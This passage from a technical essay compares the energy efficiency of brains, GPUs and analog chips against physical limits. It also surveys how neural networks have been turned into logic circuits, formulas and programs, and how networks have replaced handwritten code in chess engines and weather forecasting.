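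Chirimuuta gives the example of a person signalling with an arm. A digital code with two positions conveys one bit, whereas a code that uses the arm's angle can convey many more. Computers also use energy to stop physical properties irrelevant to the computation from interfering with it, for instance by running fans so that heat doesn't disturb the circuits.

The arm example works best at low precision. An observer who can tell apart 16 angles within a half-circle, about 11 degrees each, gets four bits. Eight bits requires 256 angles of 0.7 degrees each. In an electronic circuit limited by thermal noise, every extra bit takes four times the energy, so going from four bits to eight takes 256 times as much. A digital multiplier needs only about four times as much for the same increase. Chirimuuta accepts that digital coding has a much better signal-to-noise ratio, so digital coding isn't less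 efficient for every task. Neural networks can run at around four bits, where analog circuits are most likely to beat digital ones. The 4.4-fold lead of IBM's chip over a fully loaded H100 supports Chirimuuta's point for such work, but four-bit arithmetic on a B200 removes most of that lead.

Another weakness in the premise about waste is that a material can have unused capacity and still do a job with little energy, if it is fast or its parts are small. The brain's efficiency suggests that evolution used cells well, but it doesn't show that silicon needs more energy for every task a brain can do.

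Chirimuuta concludes from the argument about efficiency that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible, because it would have to reproduce the brain's chemical signalling as well as its electrical signals. The overhead of simulating that chemistry could be enormous, though Chirimuuta acknowledges that someone still has to estimate how much computation a chemically detailed circuit would take. But the conclusion is about machines that approximate the brain's own processes and have consciousness and understanding, and Chirimuuta leaves open that neural networks could have an "alien" form of intelligence. AGI in the ordinary sense needs the range of human abilities, by whatever method, and language models already write working software without simulating any chemistry.

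### What the digital overhead buys

Digital hardware makes models portable and their errors repeatable in return for the energy it uses, as Z1T-0 illustrates. Extropic designed the model for a chip that customers can't yet buy, but anyone can download the weights, and a volunteer has converted it to run on Apple computers. The original and converted versions produce identical text when they always choose the most likely token. Their internal scores differ slightly because the two programs add numbers in a different order, so digital results aren't always identical to the last digit. But an engineer can keep the order the same and get the same error on every run.

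When an analog chip gives a wrong answer, an engineer has to work out whether the cause was the weights, noise on that read, or a device that has drifted over time. The error may not recur on a second run, and another chip may make different errors. This also makes it harder to test a model for dangerous behaviour, because the chips that customers use aren't exactly like the one tested.

Changing the model is also easier on a GPU. Changing it on an analog array requires rewriting and recalibrating millions of devices, and Z1's fixed links ruled out the standard transformer.

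In a busy data centre, these benefits carry a moderate energy penalty. A fully loaded GPU uses between 1.6 times (a B200 at four bits) and 4.4 times (an H100 at eight bits) as much energy per operation as IBM's analog chip. The penalty is far larger in a hearing aid, a camera or a small robot, which serves one user and may run the same small network for years. Such a device also gets its input from a sensor, so it can avoid some of the conversions that make analog computing less efficient elsewhere.

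## How far present machines are from the brain and from physical limits

The human brain is a more ambitious benchmark for a GPU's energy use than IBM's analog chip. The brain is about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). That is roughly 20 watts, while a B200 GPU draws about 1,000. Comparing their efficiency also requires an estimate of how much each computes.

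### Energy per operation

Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain does. On that estimate, the brain's energy per operation is

20 watts ÷ 10¹⁵ per second = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 20 femtojoules

The B200 is fastest with four-bit numbers, a precision that Epoch AI considers in line with estimates for the brain. It performs about 7,700 trillion four-bit operations per second, so each one takes

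1,000 watts ÷ (7.7 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 130 femtojoules

The GPU therefore uses about 6.5 times as much energy per operation. But Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the two ends of it give opposite answers:

| Computation needed to match the brain | Brain's energy per operation (femtojoules) | B200 at peak speed, compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
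| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 2,000 | 15 times less energy |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 20 | 6.5 times more energy |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 0.2 | 650 times more energy |

Any figure for how many times more efficient the brain is than a GPU depends mostly on the estimate of how much the brain computes.

Peak speed also overstates the GPU's efficiency, because the GPU is often idle or waiting for memory. With four-bit weights and a single user, a B200 performs only about 32 trillion operations per second. If it still drew full power, each operation would take about 31,000 femtojoules, or 1,600 times the brain's 20. Even if the brain's computation requires only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the GPU would still use 16 times as much energy per operation. The GPU's rated power also excludes cooling and the rest of the server.

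The brain's 20 watts includes the power it uses for memory, signalling and idling, but not the power used by the heart and lungs that supply it. The whole body uses about 100 watts, and counting all of it would raise the middle estimate for the brain from 20 femtojoules to 100, close to the B200's peak figure.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

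kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.000003 femtojoules. Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, whatever it was before. The computer then no longer holds the old value, but information can't be destroyed under the laws of physics, so it has to go into the surroundings as heat. A computer that adds two eight-bit numbers and keeps only the sum has to erase about eight bits.

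Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) explains that the original formula applies only to a bit that is equally likely to be in either state and is in contact with a single source of heat, and that other cases need other formulas.

Each brain operation, at 20 femtojoules, uses enough energy to erase about 7 million bits at the theoretical minimum, and each B200 operation at the chip's peak uses enough to erase about 40 million. That minimum covers only the erasure and leaves out everything else needed to make a working switch, so these figures don't mean engineers could make either the brain or the chip millions of times more efficient.

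Landauer's limit implies that the brain, running on 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy used this limit as one of its four methods for estimating the brain's computation. Simulating a whole brain with the most detailed neuron models would take 10²⁴ FLOP/s. If every operation erases at least one bit, that is over 100 times more operations than the brain has energy for, so most of them must come from the way a digital computer simulates physics.

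Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* describes a theoretical model in which the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 1.26 times Landauer's limit. At 20 watts, that is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, which is that close to the limit only if each operation has to erase around 850 bits. The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). One reason for doubt is that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

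### Switches and wires

A real switch needs more energy than Landauer's minimum because heat can flip it at random. Epoch AI estimates that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum. A bare four-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a typical operation. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch, one operation takes about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 300 times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

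Wires usually take more energy than the transistors they connect. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging one millimetre takes

CV² = 0.2 × 0.7² ≈ 0.1 picojoules, or 100 femtojoules

This is ten times Nvidia's figure for a four-bit multiply-add. Better manufacturing has barely reduced it, because a wire's capacitance per millimetre hardly depends on the size of the chip's parts. Industry reports gave about the same capacitance per millimetre in 2022 as in 2007.

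### Cannell's case for the brain

Jacob Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limits for a machine of its size. Cannell wrote it partly to dispute the idea that AI could quickly make itself vastly more efficient.

Cannell treats the smallest possible piece of wire, about a nanometre long, as a tiny device that carries a bit as a single electron and must use energy to pass it on. A reliable signal needs about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) per piece, or roughly 100 femtojoules per millimetre. With a lower voltage and complex error correction, this could fall to about 10 femtojoules per millimetre.

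The brain has around a million kilometres of wiring, and Cannell assumes that it carries 10 bits per second on average. At 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, that takes 1 watt. A synapse doing an analog multiplication accurate to eight bits needs about 100,000 charged particles, because random variation would make the result less accurate with fewer. Each multiplication takes about 1 femtojoule, so all the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt. The theoretical minimum for wiring and synapses is therefore 1 or 2 watts, and Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses 10.

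Cannell thinks GPUs are also about a factor of ten from their practical limits, but they have to move much more data than the brain does. One pass through a network with as many weights as the brain has synapses would move about 10¹⁵ bits over 3 centimetres, from memory to processor. This would take 3 kilojoules per pass, or 300 kilowatts at 100 passes per second. In a brain, the weights stay in the synapses and only the neurons' outputs travel far, which is about 10,000 times less data. Cannell accepts that batching closes most of this gap. About 1,000 GPUs could hold such a network and run 1,000 copies of it, at 1 kilowatt or less per copy.

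### Does a signal have to cost energy?

DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these limits come from engineering, not thermodynamics. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit, and has to lose only kT ln 2 when it erases one, however reliable the bit was. Multiplication can also be digital, and erasing the 16 input bits of an eight-bit multiplication takes about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with some 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

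Cannell replied that the essay was about conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, and agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, may never be practical at room temperature, and very few people work on them.

The two sides therefore agree on Landauer's limit, and disagree mainly about whether 100 femtojoules per millimetre is close to the minimum for ordinary wires. Cannell's evidence is that the formula predicts what real chips use, but CV² predicts it too, and it depends on the voltage and doesn't divide the wire into one-nanometre pieces. Chips use about half a volt because their transistors need it to switch reliably. A wire could carry a readable signal at less than a thousandth of a volt, and since the energy falls with the square of the voltage, it would use several hundred thousand times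 less energy. To use such low voltages, engineers would need a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a new kind of switch, and neither has got past laboratory demonstrations.

An ordinary network cable uses less energy than Cannell's floor allows. It can carry 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres with about 5 watts, which is 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, including the electronics at the ends. The critics are therefore right that physics doesn't require Cannell's higher figure. But such a cable is far too thick for a chip, and Cannell's figure still describes the wires that chip makers know how to build well.

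In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a public discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised another objection. He pointed out that a synapse sends each spike with about 10,000 molecules, which the cell then has to pump back, and asked how such a process could be near any physical limit. Cannell answered that a synapse does more than pass on one bit. It stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and an analog device needs many particles to do this precisely. The random variation in 10,000 particles is about 1%, which corresponds to six or seven bits, so the molecules could be giving the synapse real precision. Cannell's answer doesn't settle whether the brain needs that precision or could get it with less energy.

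The prize went to DaemonicSigil, Steven Byrnes and Ege Erdil. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser chose them for bringing new technical arguments, so the award doesn't show who was right.

### Brains pay for communication too

The brain keeps its weights in synapses, but it still spends energy moving data. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that the human cortex spends 0.1 watts on computation and 3.5 watts on long-distance communication, 35 times as much. Most of the brain's remaining 16 watts or so goes to its other parts, cell upkeep and losses in turning glucose into usable energy.

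A busy GPU has a similar imbalance. Nvidia's figure of 10 femtojoules for a four-bit multiply-add, which counts as two operations, is 5 femtojoules per operation. The whole B200 uses 130 femtojoules per operation, or 26 times as much. The GPU's ratio is not quite comparable with the brain's, because it includes clock and control circuits as well as data movement. The brain's advantage is that it keeps the ratio this low without needing to process inputs in batches.

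Levy and Calvert also find that neurons compute about 10⁸ times less efficiently than an ideal physical device. This is hard to reconcile with the theoretical model that puts the brain at 1.26 times Landauer's limit. The finding doesn't directly contradict Cannell, because an ideal device may be impossible to build.

### The room left in conventional chips

Erdil also worked on Epoch AI's estimate of how efficient conventional chips can become. The estimate adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires, and allows a wide range for each uncertain quantity, such as a supply voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The central result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation. This is a hundredth of the brain's energy per operation if matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and about equal to it if matching the brain takes 10¹⁷.

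Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency could improve about 200-fold over Nvidia's H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000. The estimate is for 16-bit arithmetic and assumes that energy use grows with the square of the number of bits. Real chips save less energy than this assumption implies when they use fewer bits, so a B200 running at four bits is further from the limit, at about 600-fold below it. If efficiency keeps improving at the recent rate of 40% per year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years from the H100's release in 2022.

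The estimate covers only digital chips with separate memory and processor, and it mostly counts the short wires inside the arithmetic units. A chip could reach it and still waste most of its energy fetching weights. In-memory, analog and reversible computers are outside the estimate's scope and might do better.

Other estimates vary widely. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) puts conventional chips within about a factor of ten of the limits of their basic devices, and projects that an eight-bit operation will eventually use about as much energy as one synapse firing in a brain. The slides come from a team developing reversible chips, which are more attractive if conventional chips have little room left to improve. *The Physics of Intelligence*, an online article, gives 220 femtojoules per operation for Nvidia's B200 and a minimum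 of 30 to 50 set by its wires, which leaves room for a four- to sevenfold improvement. It doesn't state the precision, and Nvidia's four-bit arithmetic already uses much less energy than that minimum. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* estimates that efficiency could improve about 100-fold with present chip technology and a millionfold with technology that approaches Landauer's limit.

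### Cheaper operations and fewer operations

These figures suggest that a busy GPU wastes far less energy than its distance from Landauer's limit implies. The brain is more efficient by a factor of 6.5 on the middle estimate, and IBM's analog chip by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4. The potential gain of 200 or 600 times assumes chips that nobody can make yet, and much of it would come from better transistors and wires, which would improve both general and specialised processors. The large overhead that designers can reduce today is the factor of hundreds or more when a GPU serves a single user, and most of that comes from memory.

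Even a large energy overhead might not matter much for cost. In the prize discussion, Byrnes argued that electricity for an AGI server using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost less per hour than the minimum wage. At Epoch AI's price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the server's 20 kilowatts would cost $2 per hour. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years costs about $3,000. Cannell replied that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, and that the world's power supply, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million such servers.

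These limits concern the energy per operation, not the number of operations a task needs, so they don't apply to representation overhead. On a perfect chip, the small network that adds on a 113-hour clock would use far less energy, but it would still do about 420,000 times as many operations as the explicit program.

The brain is also inefficient at some tasks. Cannell claims efficiency only for tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and concedes that the case for inefficiency is strong when people multiply large numbers. Suppose someone takes five minutes to multiply two nine-digit numbers by hand. At 20 watts, the brain uses 6,000 joules in that time. A processor can do the multiplication with one instruction. The brain uses 24 trillion times as much energy as even an older Arm chip, for which Dally gives a figure of 250 picojoules per instruction.

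## Replacing networks with programs, and programs with networks

A processor can multiply two nine-digit numbers with one instruction because people worked out the method long ago. Nobody has worked out a comparable method for most of what neural networks do, so the networks' representation overhead on those tasks is unknown. But researchers have turned some networks into logic circuits, formulas or readable code, and engineers have replaced some handwritten programs with networks. In these cases both forms exist, so their costs can be compared.

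### Training the logic gates themselves

A digital chip needs many logic gates for each multiplication in an ordinary network. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the multiplications and trains a network whose units are single gates.

A gate with two inputs can receive four combinations of bits (00, 01, 10 and 11). Its output for each can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR, which outputs 1 if its inputs differ. Gradient descent works by making small changes, and there is no small change that turns an AND into an XOR. During training, the bits therefore become numbers between 0 and 1, and each gate becomes a formula that gives the usual answer when its inputs are exactly 0 or 1:

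- AND: ab
- OR: a + b − ab
- XOR: a + b − 2ab

Each unit computes all 16 formulas and averages them:

output = p₁f₁(a, b) + p₂f₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b)

Gradient descent adjusts the weights p, which are probabilities that add up to 1. After training, each unit keeps only its most likely gate. The wires between units are chosen at random and never change.

Three gates are enough for a crude edge detector. Take a square of four pixels that are each black (0) or white (1). One gate reads the top two pixels, another reads the bottom two, and a third combines their outputs. The circuit should output 1 only if left and right differ in both rows. Suppose that partway through training the first two gates are 90% XOR and 10% OR, and the third is 80% AND and 20% OR. The top pixels are 1 and 1, and the bottom pixels are 1 and 0, so the correct answer is 0:

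| Gate | Inputs | Output during training | Output of the finished gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 and 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | XOR gives 0 |
| Bottom row | 1 and 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 | XOR gives 1 |
| Combination | 0.1 and 1 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 | AND gives 0 |

The error of 0.28 would shrink if the top gate or the last gate gave less weight to OR, so gradient descent moves both in that direction. Once each unit has settled on its likeliest gate, the error disappears. (The circuit also accepts a checkerboard, which a larger one could rule out.)

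A full-sized network has thousands of output bits, divided into one group for each possible answer. To recognise a digit, it counts the ones in each of ten groups and picks the group with the most.

### How fast logic gate networks are

On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, the 2022 design with 48,000 gates recognised 97.69% of the digits and took 625 nanoseconds per image on one CPU thread. An ordinary network with 118,282 weights recognised 97.92% but took 14 microseconds per image, 22 times as long.

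Some of that gap comes from the hardware. A CPU is slow at multiplying matrices, but a single instruction can apply a logic gate to 64 bits, so a program can process 64 images at once. On a GPU, the same logic gate network took 6.3 nanoseconds per image and the ordinary neural network took 12.4, so the advantage fell from 22-fold to twofold.

Photographs were much harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, the largest network had 5.12 million gates and classified only 62.14% of images correctly. One reason was the random wiring, which ignores which pixels are next to each other. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) arranged the gates in small trees like the edge detector above and applied the same tree at every position in the image.

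The new design also changes how training starts. With random initial probabilities, the training signal shrinks to between a tenth and a fifth of its size at every layer, so less than 0.01% of it is left after six layers. Each unit now starts about 90% likely to pass its first input on unchanged, which preserves the signal. Without this change, accuracy in one test dropped from 85% to 76%.

| Design and test | Gates | Accuracy | Time per image |
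|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, digits | 48,000 | 97.69% | 625 nanoseconds on a CPU |
| 2022, digits | 384,000 | 98.47% | 7,000 nanoseconds on a CPU |
| 2022, photographs | 5.12 million | 62.14% | about 73,000 nanoseconds on a CPU |
| 2024, digits | 566,000 | 99.23% | 5 nanoseconds on an FPGA |
| 2024, photographs | 16 million | 80.17% | 24 nanoseconds on an FPGA |
| 2024, photographs | 61 million | 86.29% | not measured |

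A network with weights of −1 and 1 that also scored about 80% on the photographs needed 901 million gates and 45.6 microseconds on an FPGA. The logic gate network was 1,900 times faster, and the time it took to get the images onto the chip limited its speed.

*Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a circuit that recognises 98.25% of the digits and estimates that it would use 6.88 picojoules per image. At Nvidia's 10 femtojoules per four-bit multiply-add, the network with 118,282 weights would need about 1,180 picojoules for its arithmetic alone, roughly 170 times as much as the circuit.

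Training requires the most computation because every unit has to evaluate all 16 formulas. In the 2022 design, training 5 million gates took 90 hours on one GPU.

### Where logic gates stop working

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) lists later versions of the method that predict quantities and classify time series, and describes one that learns the wiring as well as the gates. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues represented each gate by the four entries of its truth table instead of 16 probabilities. This made the model four times smaller during training and cut the number of training steps by a factor of 8.5.

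These networks are still hard to scale. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested them on up to 1,000 categories of photographs, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Beyond 100 categories, none of the versions tested matched a small ordinary network with three layers of 512 neurons. Doubling the gates per layer from 256,000 to 512,000 barely helped. A likely reason is that each gate has only two inputs, so after six layers an output can depend on at most 2⁶ = 64 of a photograph's 9,216 bits.

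The same study included an artificial task in which each category was defined by fixed values for between 5 and 40 bits, while all the other bits were random. The logic gate networks beat the ordinary network on this task even with 2,000 categories. A rule of this kind is already a logical formula, whereas nobody can define a dog by the values of 40 particular bits.

Adding more gates to a layer also brings diminishing returns. Park and colleagues found that when they made a network wider, its trees became more alike, which made many of them redundant. They partly fixed this with a method resembling a mixture of experts, in which a small logic circuit selects one group of gates for each image. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, from 58.44% to 62.46%. Ordinary convolutional networks passed 80% on that test in 2016. On 200 categories of slightly larger photographs,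 the improved method scored 13.35%.

Logic gate networks have barely been tried on language. In *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5 million gates to translate short English sentences into German. The finished circuit scored 4.39 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and a small conventional network scored 5.41. The first transformer reached 28.4 on the same benchmark in 2017, with a more demanding setup. Both systems in the experiment translated poorly, so it provides little evidence about whether logic gates could work in a good translator. Park and colleagues consider reaching the scale of large language models a remaining challenge.

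### Converting a finished language model

In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) converted existing networks instead of training gates from scratch. One network was DistilGPT2 (a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-2), which they had trained to recognise the emotion in a tweet.

The conversion starts from the output and works down through the layers. At each layer, the researchers record what goes in and what comes out when the network runs on its training tweets. They look for a short set of logical rules with the same effect, of the form "if the word has property A and attends to a word with property B, put it in state C". Attention is difficult to convert because it multiplies two numbers that both change with the text. The researchers shorten both to codes of a few bits, so a small table can hold the score for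 every possible pair. At the end, each property that applies adds a whole number to the total for each emotion. The rules can be so much simpler than the network because they only have to work for inputs that actually occur.

The circuit would take about 1 to 2 microseconds per example on an FPGA. Li and colleagues estimate that on a smaller board it would use 550 to 2,400 times less energy than the network does on a GPU. The GPU in that comparison handles one example at a time, and the gap would be considerably smaller if it processed a full batch.

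Accuracy is the bigger weakness. The circuit classified 67.7% of the tweets correctly, compared with about 74.7% for the original network. A bag of words, which gives each word a fixed score and ignores word order, got 64.0%. The conversion therefore kept only about a third of the network's lead over a method that takes very little compute. For a version of BERT, the share was 45%. A frontier model also has tens of thousands of times as many weights as DistilGPT2 and performs many more tasks than classifying tweets.

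### Reading formulas out of networks

Some networks contain a formula that a person could write down. In symbolic regression, a program searches for that formula by trying many combinations of simple operations and keeping the ones that are both short and accurate. Suppose a network has learned how strongly two objects attract each other, and it outputs 16, 4 and 1 when the distance r is 1, 2 and 4. The program would reject 16/r, which gives 16, 8 and 4, and keep 16/r², which fits all three outputs.

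Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, built a software package that does this for individual parts of a network. It recovered the forces between moving bodies from networks trained on their motion, and exact solutions to several equations from physics, including the values of the constants. It also worked on the Lorenz system, a simple set of chaotic equations, where the extracted formulas made better predictions than the network they came from. This can happen because the network only approximates the law, and small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system. If the search finds the exact form of the law, it removes those errors.

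For a physical law of this kind, the formula takes less computation than the network and is more accurate. But the network made the search for the formula manageable by learning from messy data and splitting the problem into parts simple enough to have formulas.

### Turning a network into Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system meant to turn networks into whole programs instead of single formulas. MIPS first looks for the smallest recurrent network that does a task perfectly. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and updates a set of numbers that serves as its memory. MIPS then simplifies the network's weights and checks whether the values in its memory form distinct clusters. If they do, it can label the clusters with bits or whole numbers, record how each input changes the label, and search for a short formula that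 gives the same changes.

Binary addition shows how this works. The network reads two binary numbers one digit at a time, and its memory always ends up in one of four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, and here they are the current digit of the answer and the carry. If a and b are the next two digits, MIPS found these rules:

- new digit = a XOR b XOR carry
- new carry = 1 if a + b + carry is greater than 1, otherwise 0

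This is the method that the adder in a processor uses. MIPS found it without any examples of code written by people.

It solved 32 of 62 tasks. Most of the tasks were very small, such as adding up the last five numbers in a list or outputting the number from three steps back. The network had to hold only one number in memory for 16 of the 62 tasks, and 81 for the largest. The success rate is also inflated, because Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly.

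OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks when given one pair of lists and three attempts. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Current language models are far better at programming, so this comparison is out of date.

The failures are more informative. MIPS couldn't extract a program for keeping a running total on clocks with four to eight hours, although its networks had learned the task perfectly and the program is a single line. In other tasks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, or the network stored information in smoothly varying quantities that didn't form clusters. Failing to extract a program therefore doesn't prove that the network has found an efficient method, because the way the network stores its numbers may hide a short program.

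*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for small transformers, using a simple programming language designed to describe what transformers can compute. The method often recovered short, readable programs, mainly from models that also worked on longer inputs than they had seen in training. Each model was again trained on a single algorithmic task.

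### Language models that write their own replacements

A language model can write a program directly, so there is no need to extract one from its internals. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with text versions of games such as Sudoku, blackjack and 2048.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model, wrote a Python program to play each game. The system ran the program, collected its mistakes, and asked the model for a better version. It kept a tree of versions, so it could go back to an earlier one if later ones didn't improve. A version that made an illegal move scored zero, and the others scored between 0.5 and 1 depending on how well they played. After 89 rounds on average, the program played without using a language model.

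| Player | Average reward in 16 one-player games |
|---|---|
| Python program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |

The lead over GPT-5.2 is smaller than it looks. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 did better in five games, did worse in three, and tied in the other eight. All of these models are now old, and a current one would probably score higher.

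The difference in running cost should last longer. The two versions of GPT-5.2 together played 240 games for about $640, or $2.67 per game, while the program cost close to nothing to run. Lou and colleagues don't say how much the programs cost to write. If each round cost 10 cents, a program would cost about $9 to write and would pay for itself after four games.

A complete player was much harder to write for two-player games, because the program has to work out what the opponent might do. Lou and colleagues used a mixed system instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed a move, and a program it had written earlier checked whether the move was legal. In a chess competition between AI models, 78% of Flash's losses had come from illegal moves. After an average of 14.5 rounds of learning, the programs eliminated illegal moves in all 145 games tested. With this help, Flash won 56.3% of its games against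 the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

The researchers excluded nine games played in free conversation, such as Mafia, in which players have to work out who is lying. A program can check a chess move against the rules, but it has no rule for judging whether an accusation sounds convincing.

### Chess, where a network replaced handwritten rules

Chess engines reached the same division of labour from the opposite direction. For decades they consisted of a handwritten search, which tried out moves, replies and further replies, and a handwritten evaluation function, which scored the resulting positions. The evaluation function added up points for features such as extra pieces, safe kings and well-placed pawns, using values that programmers had tuned for years.

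In August 2020, the developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, added a small neural network called NNUE as an evaluation function. Yu Nasu had invented this type of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In the developers' tests, it made Stockfish more than 80 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the previous version, which was already far better than any human. The developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether in version 16.1, released in February 2024.

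A chess engine evaluates millions of positions per second, so an ordinary network would be far too slow. NNUE gets around this by making use of what a CPU does well. The first Stockfish version had 41,024 inputs for each player, and each input stood for a fact such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". The input is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it isn't. At most 30 of them can be true at once, one for every piece except the kings. They feed into 256 neurons for each player. There are three ways to compute this layer:

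| Method | Work for both players |
|---|---|
| Multiply the full matrix | 2 × 41,024 × 256 ≈ 21 million multiply-adds |
| Add the weights of the true inputs only | 2 × 30 × 256 = 15,360 additions |
| Update the previous result after a knight moves | 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions |

The last method works because most of the board stays the same from one move to the next. When a knight moves, one input switches off and another switches on, so the engine subtracts one set of weights and adds another. Only a king move forces it to start again for that player. The remaining layers are small and need about 17,400 multiply-adds with eight-bit integers, and a CPU can do many of these with a single instruction. Altogether, an evaluation takes about 1,100 times fewer operations than it would with full matrices.

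The network is still slower than the handwritten evaluation it replaced, so Stockfish looks at fewer positions per second, but it wins because it judges each one better. At fast time controls, doubling an engine's thinking time adds very roughly 60 Elo points. By that rule of thumb, the handwritten version would need about 2.5 times as much computation to catch up, which puts the network's representation overhead at about 0.4.

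The search is still an ordinary program, and choosing moves well without it takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to choose moves without searching. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, a grandmaster's level but well below Stockfish. A position is about 80 tokens, so one pass through the network takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. With the same number of operations, NNUE could evaluate about a million positions.

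### Weather, where the rules are known

Chess programmers never knew the exact value of a position, so it isn't surprising that a network could improve on their estimates. Weather is a harder test for networks, because physicists know the equations that govern the movement of air, heat and moisture. Forecasting centres have solved them on supercomputers for decades. The leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly calculates how each one changes over a few minutes.

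In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network with 36.7 million weights. It takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Running it 40 times, feeding each prediction back in, gives a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU. It was more accurate than ECMWF's main physical forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and lead time.

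ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into regular operation in February 2025. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20% better than physical models on some measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

Training also uses energy. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 TPUs, which is 1.3 million TPU-minutes, or enough time to make 1.3 million forecasts. If a physical forecast takes 1,000 times the energy of one of GraphCast's, training used the same energy as about 1,300 physical forecasts. A centre that replaced four physical forecasts a day would save that much energy in 11 months. Centres also run about 50 slightly different versions of each forecast to see how uncertain it is, and replacing all of those would save that much in about a week. This estimate applies ECMWF's ratio to a different model and leaves out failed experiments, but even if it were wrong by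 a factor of ten, the week would become a few months at most.

Much of the saving comes from updating fewer points, less often. ECMWF's model has about 6.6 million points at each of 137 heights and takes a step every 7.5 minutes. GraphCast has about a million points at each of 37 heights and takes a step every six hours. Over a ten-day forecast, the physical model makes 1.7 trillion updates and the network makes 1.5 billion, a ratio of about 1,100. The coarser grid accounts for a factor of 24, but it loses local detail. The longer steps account for the remaining factor of 48. The physical model can't take steps that long, because a strong wind crosses more than a hundred of its grid cells in six hours.

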